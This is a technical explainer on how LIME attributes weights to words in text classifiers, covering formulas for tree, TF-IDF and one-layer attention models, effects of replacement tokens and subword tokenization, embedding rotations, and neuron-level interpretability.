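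If a classifier's output is the sum of two functions, LIME's limiting weights for it are the sums of the weights for each function, even when the classifier uses embeddings. The explanation of a random forest is therefore the average of the explanations of its trees. A classifier that averages 300-dimensional word vectors is a sum of 300 functions, one per coordinate, so LIME's weight for a word is the sum of 300 effects. This additivity applies to the quantity LIME fits, so if LIME fits a probability, its weights are not the sums of the weights for the parts of the underlying score.

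### Rules and TF-IDF models

Additivity makes it possible to work out LIME's weights for decision trees. A tree that checks which words are present is a sum of simple rules, each of which outputs 1 if certain words are all present and 0 otherwise. For a rule about a single word, Mardaoui and Garreau found that LIME gives that word a weight of exactly 1 and every other word 0. If a rule requires $p$ words, then with a very large bandwidth and a long text, their formulas give each of those words a weight of about

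$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)},$$

which is 0.5 for two words and 0.3 for three. Words outside the rule get weights close to zero.

The main test case was a decision tree that outputs 1 if a Yelp review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". LIME gave these three words the largest weights, with "food" ahead of the other two, as the theory predicted.

LIME gives near-zero weights to words that the classifier ignores, but these weights are not always exactly zero. In the example "This is not bad.", LIME gave weights of about −0.07 to "This" and "is", which the classifier ignored. For tabular data, LIME provably ignores features that the model doesn't use. Mardaoui and Garreau could not prove this for text, and no such proof is possible in general.

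For a linear classifier on TF-IDF vectors, LIME's weight for word $j$ is approximately

$$1.36 \times \lambda_j \times \phi_j,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the classifier's own weight for the word and $\phi_j$ is the word's TF-IDF value in the text. So LIME ranks the words in the order of their actual contributions to the output. The factor is greater than 1 because the classifier rescales every TF-IDF vector to length 1. When LIME removes some words, the values of the remaining ones go up.

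This formula's derivation assumes an infinite bandwidth, and it is partly luck that the formula also matched LIME's output well at the default one. The derivation replaces the average of a curved function with the function of an average, which underestimates the factor. Without this shortcut, the factor for a long text is 1.6 at infinite bandwidth, and the default bandwidth lowers it to about 1.3, close to the formula's 1.36.

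These results, like the recall test on sparse models, concern classifiers whose features are words. In a TF-IDF model, a removed word gets a value of 0, as it would in any text that lacks it, but an embedding model has no natural value for a missing word.

### A word's average effect in shortened texts

Any function of a mask is a sum of rules like those above, each multiplied by some number. So Mardaoui and Garreau's formula for rules also gives an approximate reading of LIME's weights for more complicated classifiers, provided the text is long and the words interact in small groups. Let $\Delta_j(t)$ be the average change in the output when word $j$ is added to a text that keeps a random share $t$ of the other words. Then

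$$w_j \approx \int_0^1 \rho(t)\, \Delta_j(t)\, dt,$$

where $\rho(t)$ is proportional to $t(1-t)$ times the kernel weight of a text that keeps a share $t$ of its words, scaled so that it integrates to 1. The factor $t(1-t)$ is small near both ends because LIME learns little about a word from masks that nearly all contain it or nearly all lack it.

LIME's weight for a word is the word's average effect over texts of many lengths. These texts keep half of their words on average when the bandwidth is infinite, and about 63% with the library's default. The weight approaches the effect of removing the word from the complete text only when the bandwidth is very small.

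Consider a long review in which only "not" and "bad" matter and the classifier's outputs are the same as in the earlier example. Adding "bad" then raises the output by 0.5 if "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 if not, so

$$\Delta_{\text{bad}}(t) = -0.4 + 0.9t.$$

The weight for "bad" is 0.05 with an infinite bandwidth and about 0.17 with the default, and it rises towards 0.5 as the bandwidth shrinks towards zero. All three values correctly describe the same classifier, but they measure the word's effect differently because the bandwidth sets how much LIME counts perturbed texts that are far from the original.

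A word's weight can even change sign as the bandwidth changes. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted LIME's weight for the word "came" in one text and found that it was negative at a bandwidth of about 10 on the library's scale and positive above 20. This can happen if a word lowers the output in nearly complete texts and raises it in texts that are missing many words. The weight of "came" is positive at the default of 25, but Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

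This choice is hard to avoid for embedding models. A bag-of-words model with one weight per word has nearly the same $\Delta_j(t)$ at every length, so the bandwidth matters little. In a transformer, a word's effect depends on which other words are present, and removing a third of a text's words at random also breaks up many of its phrases. If each word of a two-word phrase is kept with probability 0.63, the whole phrase is kept only about 40% of the time.

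### The large-bandwidth formula

For an infinite bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau also give a formula that needs no assumption about how words interact:

$$w_j \approx 3\,\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ present}] - \frac{3}{d} \sum_{k=1}^{d} \mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ present}].$$

This formula gives a word a high weight if the model's average output on altered texts that contain the word is higher than the same average for a typical word.

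The formula is an approximation for large documents, with an error of order $1/d$, and it can mislead for classifiers that spread their output over many words. Suppose the output is linear in the mask, with coefficients $b_1, \dots, b_d$. Least squares returns these coefficients. The formula instead returns

$$\frac{d+1}{d-1}\left(b_j - \bar{b}\right),$$

where $\bar{b}$ is the mean of the coefficients. The factor in front is close to 1 for a long text, so the formula essentially returns the coefficients minus their mean.

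If only five words out of 100 matter, the mean coefficient is small and subtracting it changes little. But in the averaging classifier, every coefficient is of order $1/T$, and so is the mean. The replacement token contributes $u \cdot h/T$ to every coefficient, so subtracting the mean removes its effect. Someone who relied on the formula would conclude that the choice of token doesn't affect LIME's weights for an averaging classifier, when it can reverse their signs.

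### A one-layer attention model

Attention lets a classifier give some words a larger share of the output than others, whereas an averaging classifier gives every word the same share. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out LIME's weights for a small classifier with attention in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*.

The model has room for $T_{\max}$ tokens and fills any unused positions with the vector of the unknown-word token. It adds a position vector to each token's embedding and computes two things from the sum. One is a value vector $v_t$, which holds what the token can contribute to the output. The other is a key vector $k_t$, which the model compares with a query vector $q$ that belongs to a special classification marker. The comparison gives each position a strength, and dividing by the total of all the strengths gives its share of attention:

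$$g_t = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_t}{\sqrt{d_{\text{att}}}}\right), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{g_t}{\sum_u g_u},$$

where $d_{\text{att}}$ is the length of the key vectors. The model adds up the value vectors in proportion to these shares, and a final linear layer $W$ turns the sum into a score:

$$f(x) = W \sum_{t=1}^{T_{\max}} \alpha_t v_t.$$

A positive score means a favourable review. The full model averages several such units, called attention heads. LIME's weights are additive, so analysing one head is enough.

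LIME replaces removed words with the unknown-word token. Let $v_{h,j}$ be the value vector of that token at the position of word $j$, and let $\alpha_{h,j}$ be the attention that position would get in a text made up only of unknown-word tokens. Lopardo and colleagues derived the approximation

$$w_j \approx \frac{3}{2}\, W\left(\alpha_j v_j - \alpha_{h,j} v_{h,j}\right).$$

This weight has the same structure as the one for the averaging classifier. LIME compares the word's contribution (its attention times its value) with what the replacement token would contribute in the same place. When the two match, the weight is close to zero, even if the word has a large effect on the output. The paper concludes that users should choose the replacement token's embedding with care.

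If the final layer cancels a word's value, so that $Wv_j = 0$, the word contributes nothing however much attention it gets. The attention weight $\alpha_j$ then drops out of the formula for the word's LIME weight, and the paper describes this as an advantage of LIME over raw attention weights. The remaining term is minus the contribution of the replacement token, which is zero only if that token is neutral.

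LIME's weights also differ from attention weights in having a sign. In the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable", the word "popular" had the highest average and the highest maximum attention weight, while LIME gave "questionable" a large negative weight.

The theorem's published statement includes an error term that grows with $T_{\max}$, which must be a misprint. For a text of $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon}$ words, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the proof gives error terms of order $T_{\max}^{-3/2}$ and $T_{\max}^{\varepsilon - 2}$. Both shrink faster than the weights, which are of order $1/T_{\max}$.

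The factor of 3/2 also appears to be wrong. If all positions get equal attention, the model is an averaging classifier, and the exact result for that classifier has a factor of 1. The discrepancy comes from a step in the proof that considers only altered texts that keep word $j$. The proof treats every number of removed words as equally likely in these texts, but a word is more likely to survive when LIME removes few others. With the probabilities Mardaoui and Garreau derived for this case, the factor becomes 1. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the signs or order of the weights, and the comparison with the replacement token still holds.

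### How well does the attention formula hold up?

Lopardo and colleagues trained their model on IMDb film reviews, with inputs of up to 256 tokens, and compared the formula with the output of the official LIME library. The Euclidean distance between LIME's weights and the predicted ones averaged 0.808 over the test set, with a standard deviation of 0.219. Their example review has 71 distinct words, with plotted weights between −1.5 and 1. An error of 0.808 spread evenly over those words would be about 0.1 per word. The formula should therefore be accurate enough to identify the most influential words in such a review, but not to predict small weights reliably.

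The proof assumes that no word occurs twice. The test included real reviews, which repeat words, so moderate repetition seems to do little harm. But if a text consisted of two words repeated many times, removing every occurrence of one would change about half of the attention strengths at once, and the approximations in the proof would fail.

The formula also assumes that the text fills only a small part of the available window, so that removing a word barely changes the total attention. In a short window, each word's share of attention depends more on the other words. Suppose "the", "good" and "film" have attention strengths of 1, 4 and 1, and their values contribute 0, 2 and 0 to the score. With no padding, the text scores $4 \times 2/6 = 1.33$. If LIME replaces "the" with a token whose value contributes 0 but whose strength is 3, "good" gets half of the attention instead of two thirds,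 and the score falls to 1. LIME therefore tends to give "the" a positive weight, although neither "the" nor its replacement contributes anything directly. A replacement token in an attention model must have the right strength as well as the right value to be neutral.

The paper's model has one layer and omits the shortcuts between layers and most of the non-linear steps found in real transformers. The paper warns that approximation errors could accumulate from layer to layer. It also reports a trained classifier with six layers and six heads, which reached 82.22% accuracy, but it has no formula to test on that classifier. Instead, it compares LIME's weights for one review with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.424, or 0.672 when the signs of LIME's weights were ignored. This suggests that words with more attention tend to get larger weights, whether positive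 or negative, but a single review doesn't show that the formula extends to deeper models.

The same paper derives the gradient of the model, which gives different word scores from LIME's except for one shared term.

### Removing one word changes the vectors of others

In the averaging classifier and the one-layer model, each word has a value that doesn't depend on the other words. A deeper transformer uses contextual vectors, so removing one word can change what all the others contribute.

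The phrase "not bad" gives a toy example of how this affects LIME. Suppose the classifier scores each word in context and averages the two scores. "Not" always scores 0, while "bad" scores −2 alone and +2 after "not". Removing a word replaces it with a token that scores 0 and doesn't affect the other word's score.

| Text | Score from "not" | Score from "bad" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0 | +2 | 1 |
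| not | 0 | – | 0 |
| bad | – | −2 | −1 |
| (both replaced) | – | – | 0 |

When all samples count equally, LIME gives "not" a weight of 1 and "bad" a weight of 0. Yet the vector for "not" never adds anything to the output, and in the full text the whole positive score comes from the vector for "bad". LIME's weights measure the average effect of having each word in the text, including its effect on other words' vectors. They are useful for estimating how the output would respond to an edit, but they don't show which vectors contributed to the final layer's output, whatever the bandwidth or number of samples.

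The replacement token also has a contextual vector. Since BERT learned to predict hidden words, the vector at a masked position probably reflects the words that would fit there. In "a truly ___ masterpiece", most words that fit are favourable. If the masked position contributes about as much as "wonderful" would, LIME gives "wonderful" a small weight, because the rest of the sentence already implies a word like it. In effect, $h$ differs in every altered text, and the weight compares the word with an average over these vectors.

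Replacing a word with an unknown-word token has a different effect from replacing it with a mask symbol. Deleting the word differs from both because it moves every later word to a new position. Whether a classifier's outputs on such texts mean anything is a separate problem.

### Words and subword tokens

Lopardo and colleagues treat each word as one token in their analysis of the attention model, and leave the mismatch between words and subword tokens to future work. When LIME removes "scrolling" from a text that BERT will read, it removes both of the word's tokens, "scroll" and "##ing", and gives them a single weight.

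The string that replaces a removed word can affect the model's output more than the word's absence does. A subword tokenizer does not necessarily convert LIME's default string, "UNKWORDZ", into the model's unknown-word token. It might split the string into "un", "##k", "##word" and "##z". The model learned a vector for each piece from ordinary text, so LIME may be replacing the removed word with fragments that have meanings of their own.

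Replacing a word with several tokens also makes the text longer. Suppose the averaging classifier is given "the good film" and each removed word becomes four pieces, all with a score of 0. Replacing "the" gives a text of six tokens, and the score drops from 0.67 to 0.33. An equal-weight fit over all eight masks now gives "good" a weight of 0.39 and the neutral words, "the" and "film", 0.11 each. The neutral words had weights of −0.33 with plain deletion and 0 with a single neutral token. So for the same classifier and sentence, they get positive, negative or zero weights depending on how many tokens replace them.

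Software libraries handle this differently. ferret runs LIME on the model's token IDs instead of on words. "UNKWORDZ" then serves only as an internal marker for masked tokens, so the tokenizer never splits it. Each weight belongs to one token, but the reader may have to interpret separate weights for "scroll" and "##ing". Adding them gives the weight for the whole word only if the two pieces don't interact, and pieces of a word usually do.

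The software company Seldon chose to remove whole words rather than word pieces in its Alibi library because it considers them easier to interpret. Alibi replaces a word's first piece with the mask symbol and deletes the other pieces. Each removed word leaves one token, so removing a word of several pieces shortens the text and shifts the position of the words after it.

With DIANNA, as with the original library, users can choose the model's own mask symbol as the replacement string. If they write it in the exact form the tokenizer requires, it should become a single token. A small spelling difference is enough to split it into several tokens, and LIME gives no warning. Users can check by running the tokenizer on one altered text and counting the tokens.

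## Why not explain the embedding coordinates themselves?

In principle, LIME could explain an embedding-based classifier in terms of the embedding coordinates. It would add random noise to every coordinate of every word vector instead of deleting words, then record the classifier's outputs and fit a linear model with one weight per coordinate.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues analysed this procedure for numerical data in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021). They proved that, as the number of noisy copies grows, the weights converge to the classifier's average gradient near the input, which is the average rate at which the output changes with each coordinate. They also proved that similar inputs then get similar weights. This guarantee is better than any available for LIME on text, but it is useful only if the reader can interpret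 the coordinates.

The toy classifier averages word scores, with weights of 3 and 4 on the two coordinates. For "good film", the surrogate would give weights of 1.5 and 2 to the coordinates of "good" and the same weights to those of "film". Any other two-word text would get the same four numbers, so they describe the classifier correctly but don't show which word mattered. The procedure also needs a classifier that accepts vectors, so it can't be used with a web service that accepts only text.

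### Rotation changes the weights but not the predictions

Suppose someone rotates all the toy word vectors by the same angle and rotates the classifier's weights with them:

| Clockwise rotation | Vector for "good" | Vector for "film" | Classifier's weights | Scores of "good" and "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (3, 4) | 4.8 and 0 |
| 53° | (0.96, −0.28) | (0, −1) | (5, 0) | 4.8 and 0 |
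| 90° | (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (4, −3) | 4.8 and 0 |

The three classifiers give the same output on every text, but the weight on the second coordinate is 4, 0 or −3 depending on the choice of axes. The −3 in the last row is therefore not evidence that the second coordinate counts against a favourable review.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. A rotation matrix $R$ satisfies $R^\top R = I$, so

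$$(Ru) \cdot (Re) = u^\top R^\top R\, e = u \cdot e.$$

Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves this for models that put a linear layer on learned embeddings, and advises against interpreting the coordinate values. The same is true of a neural network whose first step multiplies each word vector by a matrix $W$, because replacing $W$ with $WR^\top$ cancels the rotation. LIME's word weights don't have this problem. For the averaging classifier, they depend only on dot products, so LIME gives the same explanation for all three versions in the table.

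Such rotations also arise in practice. Word2vec's training objective depends only on the dot products between word vectors and context vectors, so rotating both sets together leaves it unchanged. Zobnin (2017), in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, showed that if two training runs produce nearly the same angles between word vectors, the two sets of vectors differ by little more than a rotation or reflection. A developer who retrained the embeddings and the classifier could therefore get different coordinate weights even if the classifier behaved the same. BERT's axes are less arbitrary because it rescales each coordinate by its own learned factor, but that doesn't make them interpretable.

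### More weights than samples

A 20-word text has 6,000 coordinates with 300-dimensional word vectors, or 15,360 with BERT's 768-dimensional vectors if each word is one token. By default, LIME queries the classifier on 5,000 altered texts. A linear model with more weights than observations and no penalty can fit almost any set of outputs exactly, and in infinitely many ways, so its R-squared would be 1 even if the outputs were random.

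Agarwal and colleagues derived a bound on the number of samples that grows in proportion to $d \ln d$ for $d$ features. Going from 20 word features to 6,000 coordinates raises the bound by a factor of several hundred if nothing else changes. Their experiments needed far fewer samples than the bound, and a patient user can run more queries, so the extra features make the explanation slower to compute but not impossible.

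Lasso can sometimes find the right weights from few samples if most of the true weights are zero. But the number of non-zero weights depends on the choice of axes. In the table, the classifier has one non-zero weight after a rotation of 53° and two in the other rows.

### Most points match no word

A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens occupies 30,000 points in the embedding space, and adding random noise to a token's embedding almost never produces another of these points. In the toy space, the point halfway between "good" and "film" is (0.8, 0). The classifier gives this point a score of 2.4, although no token in any text maps to it.

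In a space with many dimensions, noise also rarely points towards another word. A random direction in 300 dimensions typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{300}$, or 0.06, with any given direction. Noise that moves "good" by a distance of 1 therefore moves it only about 0.06 towards "great" or away from it. Most of the surrogate's training data comes from changes that no edit to the text could make. This does no harm if the classifier is linear, but a neural network has learned from vectors of real words, and its outputs elsewhere may be erratic.

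In *MASE*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to unrestricted noise. Their method instead multiplies each word's whole vector by a random factor close to 1, which changes the vector's length but not its direction. The surrogate then has one weight per word, 20 instead of 6,000, and rotating the embedding space doesn't change these weights. The scaled vector for "good" still doesn't correspond to any word, but it is at least a stronger or weaker version of the original.

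For the averaging classifier, MASE compares each word with a reference, as LIME does. Ignoring a step that normalizes the vectors, MASE gives word $j$ a weight of $u \cdot e_j / T$, which is LIME's weight when the replacement vector is all zeros. The reference is therefore the origin of the embedding space, which is no more neutral than an arbitrary replacement token. So Yang and colleagues aren't quite right here when they also say that MASE removes the uncertainty about what should replace a missing word.

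### Swapping words for other words

Replacing words with other real words would avoid the empty regions of the space, but a mask doesn't show which replacement was used. Suppose "awful" has the vector (−0.8, −0.6) and so a score of −4.8. "Great film" gets an output of 2.65 and "awful film" gets −2.4, yet both have the mask (0, 1). They are also the same distance from "good film", so LIME gives both a weight of 0.50. The best prediction any surrogate could make for that mask is the average, about 0.13, which is wrong for both texts.

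Measuring distance between embeddings instead of masks would separate these two texts, but it would not reliably separate "good" from "bad", because "bad" was the second-nearest neighbour of "good" among word2vec's vectors.

Some methods generate altered texts by moving through a space of vectors but give the explanation in words. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) fits its surrogate to a bag of words because people find the generator's coordinates harder to understand.

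### What a list of words leaves out

Explaining embedding models in words also has a drawback. The toy classifier raises the score for a word if its vector points in the direction (3, 4), and this rule describes everything the classifier does, but LIME can't express it. LIME gives "good" a positive weight in one review and "great" a positive weight in another, and readers have to guess that the two have a common cause. They can't tell from either explanation what the classifier would do with "terrific".

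The loss is greater when the evidence is spread over many words. Suppose a review has 40 different words that each score 2, so its output is also 2. With a replacement token that scores 0, LIME gives each word a weight of 0.05. A list of six words would account for only 0.3 of the output of 2, and it would not show that the classifier was responding to favourable vocabulary throughout the review. Similarly, no list of image patches could explain the label of the sepia photographs.

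### Giving the axes meanings

One reply is to keep the coordinates and make them readable. Since rotation leaves predictions unchanged, a researcher can choose the most informative axes. The 53° rotation puts everything the toy classifier uses on the first axis, which the researcher could then reasonably label "favourable".

Madsen and colleagues describe a method that searches for a rotation in which each row or column of the embedding table has only a few large values. Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, compare three other ways of finding readable axes by rotation and note that a high-quality sentiment classifier needs only a couple of dimensions. But rotation alone can't make every axis readable. Zobnin scored an axis highly if similar words had similar values on it, and proved that rotation doesn't change the average score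 over all axes, so it can raise some axes' scores only by lowering others.

Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, went beyond rotation by training an autoencoder, a network that converts a vector into another form and then reconstructs the original from it. The autoencoder turned each 300-dimensional word vector into 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1, with penalties that pushed most of them to zero. They showed workers the four words with the highest values on an axis, mixed with one intruder word, and asked them to pick it out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

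| Original vectors | Intruder found, original axes | Intruder found, SPINE axes | Sentiment accuracy, original | Sentiment accuracy, SPINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23.0% | 68.4% | 71.4% | 72.4% |
| word2vec | 26.1% | 74.8% | 73.5% | 72.7% |

GloVe is another set of pre-trained word vectors. On the original axes, the workers did little better than chance, which is direct evidence that people can't read these coordinates. SPINE's axes were much clearer. On one axis where "internet" had a high value, the top words were "browser", "app" and "downloads". The word "remote" had high values on one axis about villages and on another about buttons and keyboards.

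SPINE's vectors lost little accuracy at 1,000 dimensions. With 2,000 or more, the axes became still clearer, but performance on other tasks fell severely. Subramanian and colleagues point out that vectors with one dimension per word, which amount to a bag of words, would be fully interpretable but much less useful. SPINE also doesn't explain an existing classifier, because a developer has to train a new one on the new vectors. *Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Word Embeddings for Biomedical Domain* (2020) later applied the approach to medical vocabulary.

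### Concept directions and learned features

A concept direction is a direction in a model's vector space that corresponds to an idea such as "favourable", and it need not line up with any axis. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the score of a linear classifier with weights $u$ changes by $u \cdot v$ for each unit that a word moves along $v$. For $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, the toy classifier's score changes by 5 per unit. Rotating the space rotates both $u$ and $v$, so the change is still 5.

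Concept directions can also come from inside a model, where the vectors depend on context. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a technique to identify the concepts that a language model is ready to put into words at a given point in its processing. The technique uses a single linear map for each layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

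Sparse autoencoders find thousands of directions at once, without labels. They work much like SPINE, but on a language model's internal activations instead of fixed word vectors. Anthropic (2023), an AI company, used them because it found that single neurons were not natural units for people to understand. It decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including one for legal language and one for Hebrew text. Explanations could use features like these, giving "legal language: +0.3" instead of a list of legal terms. However, the autoencoder reproduces the model's activations only approximately, so the explanation would describe that approximation.

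By 2026 researchers were less sure that they needed this extra model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's own neurons were as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder's. Most interpretability tools still relied on learned features and directions in November 2026, according to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). In December, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term project of decomposing models completely, towards work with nearer uses in safety.

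### Why neurons are different from word-vector coordinates

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a non-linear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. For example, it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) anticlockwise by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). In general, no adjustment to the next layer's weights can undo this difference on every input.

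The coordinates of a word vector usually go straight into a matrix multiplication, so changing the matrix can cancel out a rotation of the vectors. A network's neurons can be reordered or rescaled without changing its outputs, but they can't be mixed freely. The combination of inputs a neuron responds to is therefore a property of the trained network. It makes sense to look for a neuron's meaning, though that meaning may not be simple.

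In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. It estimated that about 90% of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job.

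Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron's contribution is easy to describe.

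*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage chosen for the neuron or random text would activate it. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons studied raised the first model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Another objection is the number of neurons a model needs. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) found that keeping the rise in loss to 2.9% took about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model and about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron had a clear label, an explanation that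 listed them all would be too long to read. These models predict the next word, however, and a classifier that only has to separate two categories may need far fewer features.

### Using LIME to describe an internal feature

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) treats a BERT classifier as a large network that computes internal features, followed by a linear layer that adds them up. Wong and colleagues refitted that last layer with a penalty that set most of its weights to zero, then tested how much of the accuracy came from the five features with the largest weights. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

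| Task | Ordinary layer, all features | Ordinary layer, top five | Sparse layer, all features | Sparse layer, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 91.5% | 53.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Toxic comments | 83.3% | 55.4% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

To find out what a feature responds to, Wong and colleagues ran LIME with the feature's value as the output instead of the classifier's probability. They did this for the sentences that activated the feature most strongly and combined the important words into a word cloud. The explanation of a prediction then consists of a few weighted features, each described by a group of words. This recovers some of what a list of words leaves out, because a group can include words from different texts.

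The word clouds still depend on how LIME removes words, cover only the sentences where a feature is strongest, and describe a modified classifier. Wong and colleagues examined a toxic-comment classifier known to treat mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity. With the sparse layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for toxicity. The bias was also present with the model's ordinary layer, but it was less apparent in the word clouds.

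The method was most informative on a second version of that model, which its developers had trained to remove the bias. Identity words no longer appeared as evidence of toxicity, but they made up 43% of the word clouds for features that count against toxicity. Wong and colleagues checked this by editing comments that the classifier, with its sparse layer, had correctly labelled toxic. Adding the word "christianity" to the end of one comment lowered its toxicity score from 0.51 to 0.45, which changed its label to non-toxic.

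## Do texts with deleted words mislead the classifier?

Classifiers learn from complete texts, but most of LIME's altered copies are fragments. Critics object that a surrogate fitted to these copies describes how the classifier handles inputs unlike its training data (out-of-distribution inputs) rather than how it handled the text the user asked about.

Some alteration is unavoidable because most models need all of their features to make a prediction, as *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out. *LIME-LLM* (2026) calls texts with deleted words "broken" and has a language model fill the gaps instead.

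To see how fragments can distort an explanation, suppose two classifiers learned from reviews that included "not bad" and "bad", but never "not" by itself or an empty text:

| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| not bad | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| bad | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| not | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| (empty) | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The classifiers agree on both real reviews. The training data did not determine their outputs in the last two rows, yet an equal-weight fit to all four texts gives "bad" a weight of 0.4 for classifier A and −0.4 for classifier B. A model's odd behaviour on altered inputs can therefore make its explanations misleading even if its predictions on real texts are sensible.

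### How unusual are the altered texts?

In *Sentence-Based Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) measured how far word removal shifts a text's embedding. They made two altered versions of each of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, one missing a random sentence and the other missing the same number of randomly chosen words. They ran BERT on every version and kept the final vector of the special marker at the start of the text. They compared the altered vectors with the originals using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to form the other. The distance was 8.6 after word removal and 4.1 after sentence removal.

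Scattered deletions shifted the vectors about twice as far as removing the same amount of text in one piece. Rychener and colleagues conclude that texts missing a sentence stay in-distribution, but a distance of 4.1 can't show that by itself. Two sets of unaltered passages would also be some distance apart, and the paper doesn't report how far.

A second experiment removed only five words from each text, about one per sentence. A random forest was then trained to predict from a text's vector whether the text had been altered. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the forest's accuracy on Wikipedia passages for BERT and three related transformers.

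| Model | Five words removed | One sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81% | 57% |
| DistilBERT | 79% | 56% |
| RoBERTa | 86% | 70% |
| ELECTRA | 92% | 60% |

Five missing words were easier to detect than a missing sentence, even though sentences in these passages average about 27 words. RoBERTa's accuracy at detecting a missing sentence still reached 76% on news articles, Amazon reviews and Reddit posts.

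These experiments used general-purpose language models that had not been trained as classifiers. They also show only that the vectors differ. The forest might detect missing words using a part of the vector that a sentiment classifier would ignore.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) removed the same randomly chosen tokens in several ways and compared the classifiers' accuracy. On film reviews, BERT classifiers were up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate when zeros replaced the removed tokens' vectors than when a mask symbol replaced the tokens. The gap must come from how the classifiers react to the form of the removal, since both versions withheld the same words.

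### Confident predictions on nonsense

Sometimes deletion changes the output too little. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) introduced input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence and stops before the prediction changes. They also explored several orders of deletion at once to find the shortest possible inputs.

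The experiments covered three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and answering questions about an image. In each task, only one part of the input, such as the question, was shortened, to an average of between 1.5 and 2.3 words. In one example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did". The model still picked the right answer from the paragraph, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People's scores on the paragraph questions fell from 81 to 32 out of 100 with the shortened versions.

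Input reduction searches for fragments of a text that keep the model confident. Its results show that such fragments exist, but not that LIME often produces them when it deletes words at random. The results also come from models built before BERT.

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, ran a similar test on RoBERTa without searching for the worst case. They deleted the half of each text's tokens that mattered least according to the model's gradients. RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same for 82.5% of film reviews, compared with 50% expected by chance. The deletions reduced one review, "A by-the-numbers effort that won't do much to enhance the franchise," to little more than "won do to franchise", and RoBERTa classified both versions as negative with 99.96% confidence. Its average confidence was 99.1% over all the ways they scrambled film reviews, compared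 with 99.8% on the originals. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) found in *Out of Order* that 75% to 90% of correct predictions by BERT-based classifiers also stayed the same when the words were randomly shuffled.

These results are partly good for LIME. A sum of word weights can accurately describe a classifier that relies on a few keywords, and a review reduced to "dull, lifeless" is still recognisably hostile. But LIME can't use the classifier's confidence to filter out meaningless copies, because the classifier is about as confident on those as on real texts.

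Feng and colleagues also found that a word's importance can change abruptly as other words are deleted. In "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks?", "advertisement" was the most important word and "QuickBooks" the least. After they deleted "QuickBooks", "advertisement" became the least important of the remaining words. LIME averages a word's effect over many texts with deleted words, so its weights don't show such changes.

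### When is behaviour on fragments enough?

One reply to the objection is that the classifier's behaviour on broken text is still its behaviour. Hase and colleagues accept this for any single trained model, because if replacing some words lowers its confidence, the replacement undoubtedly caused the drop.

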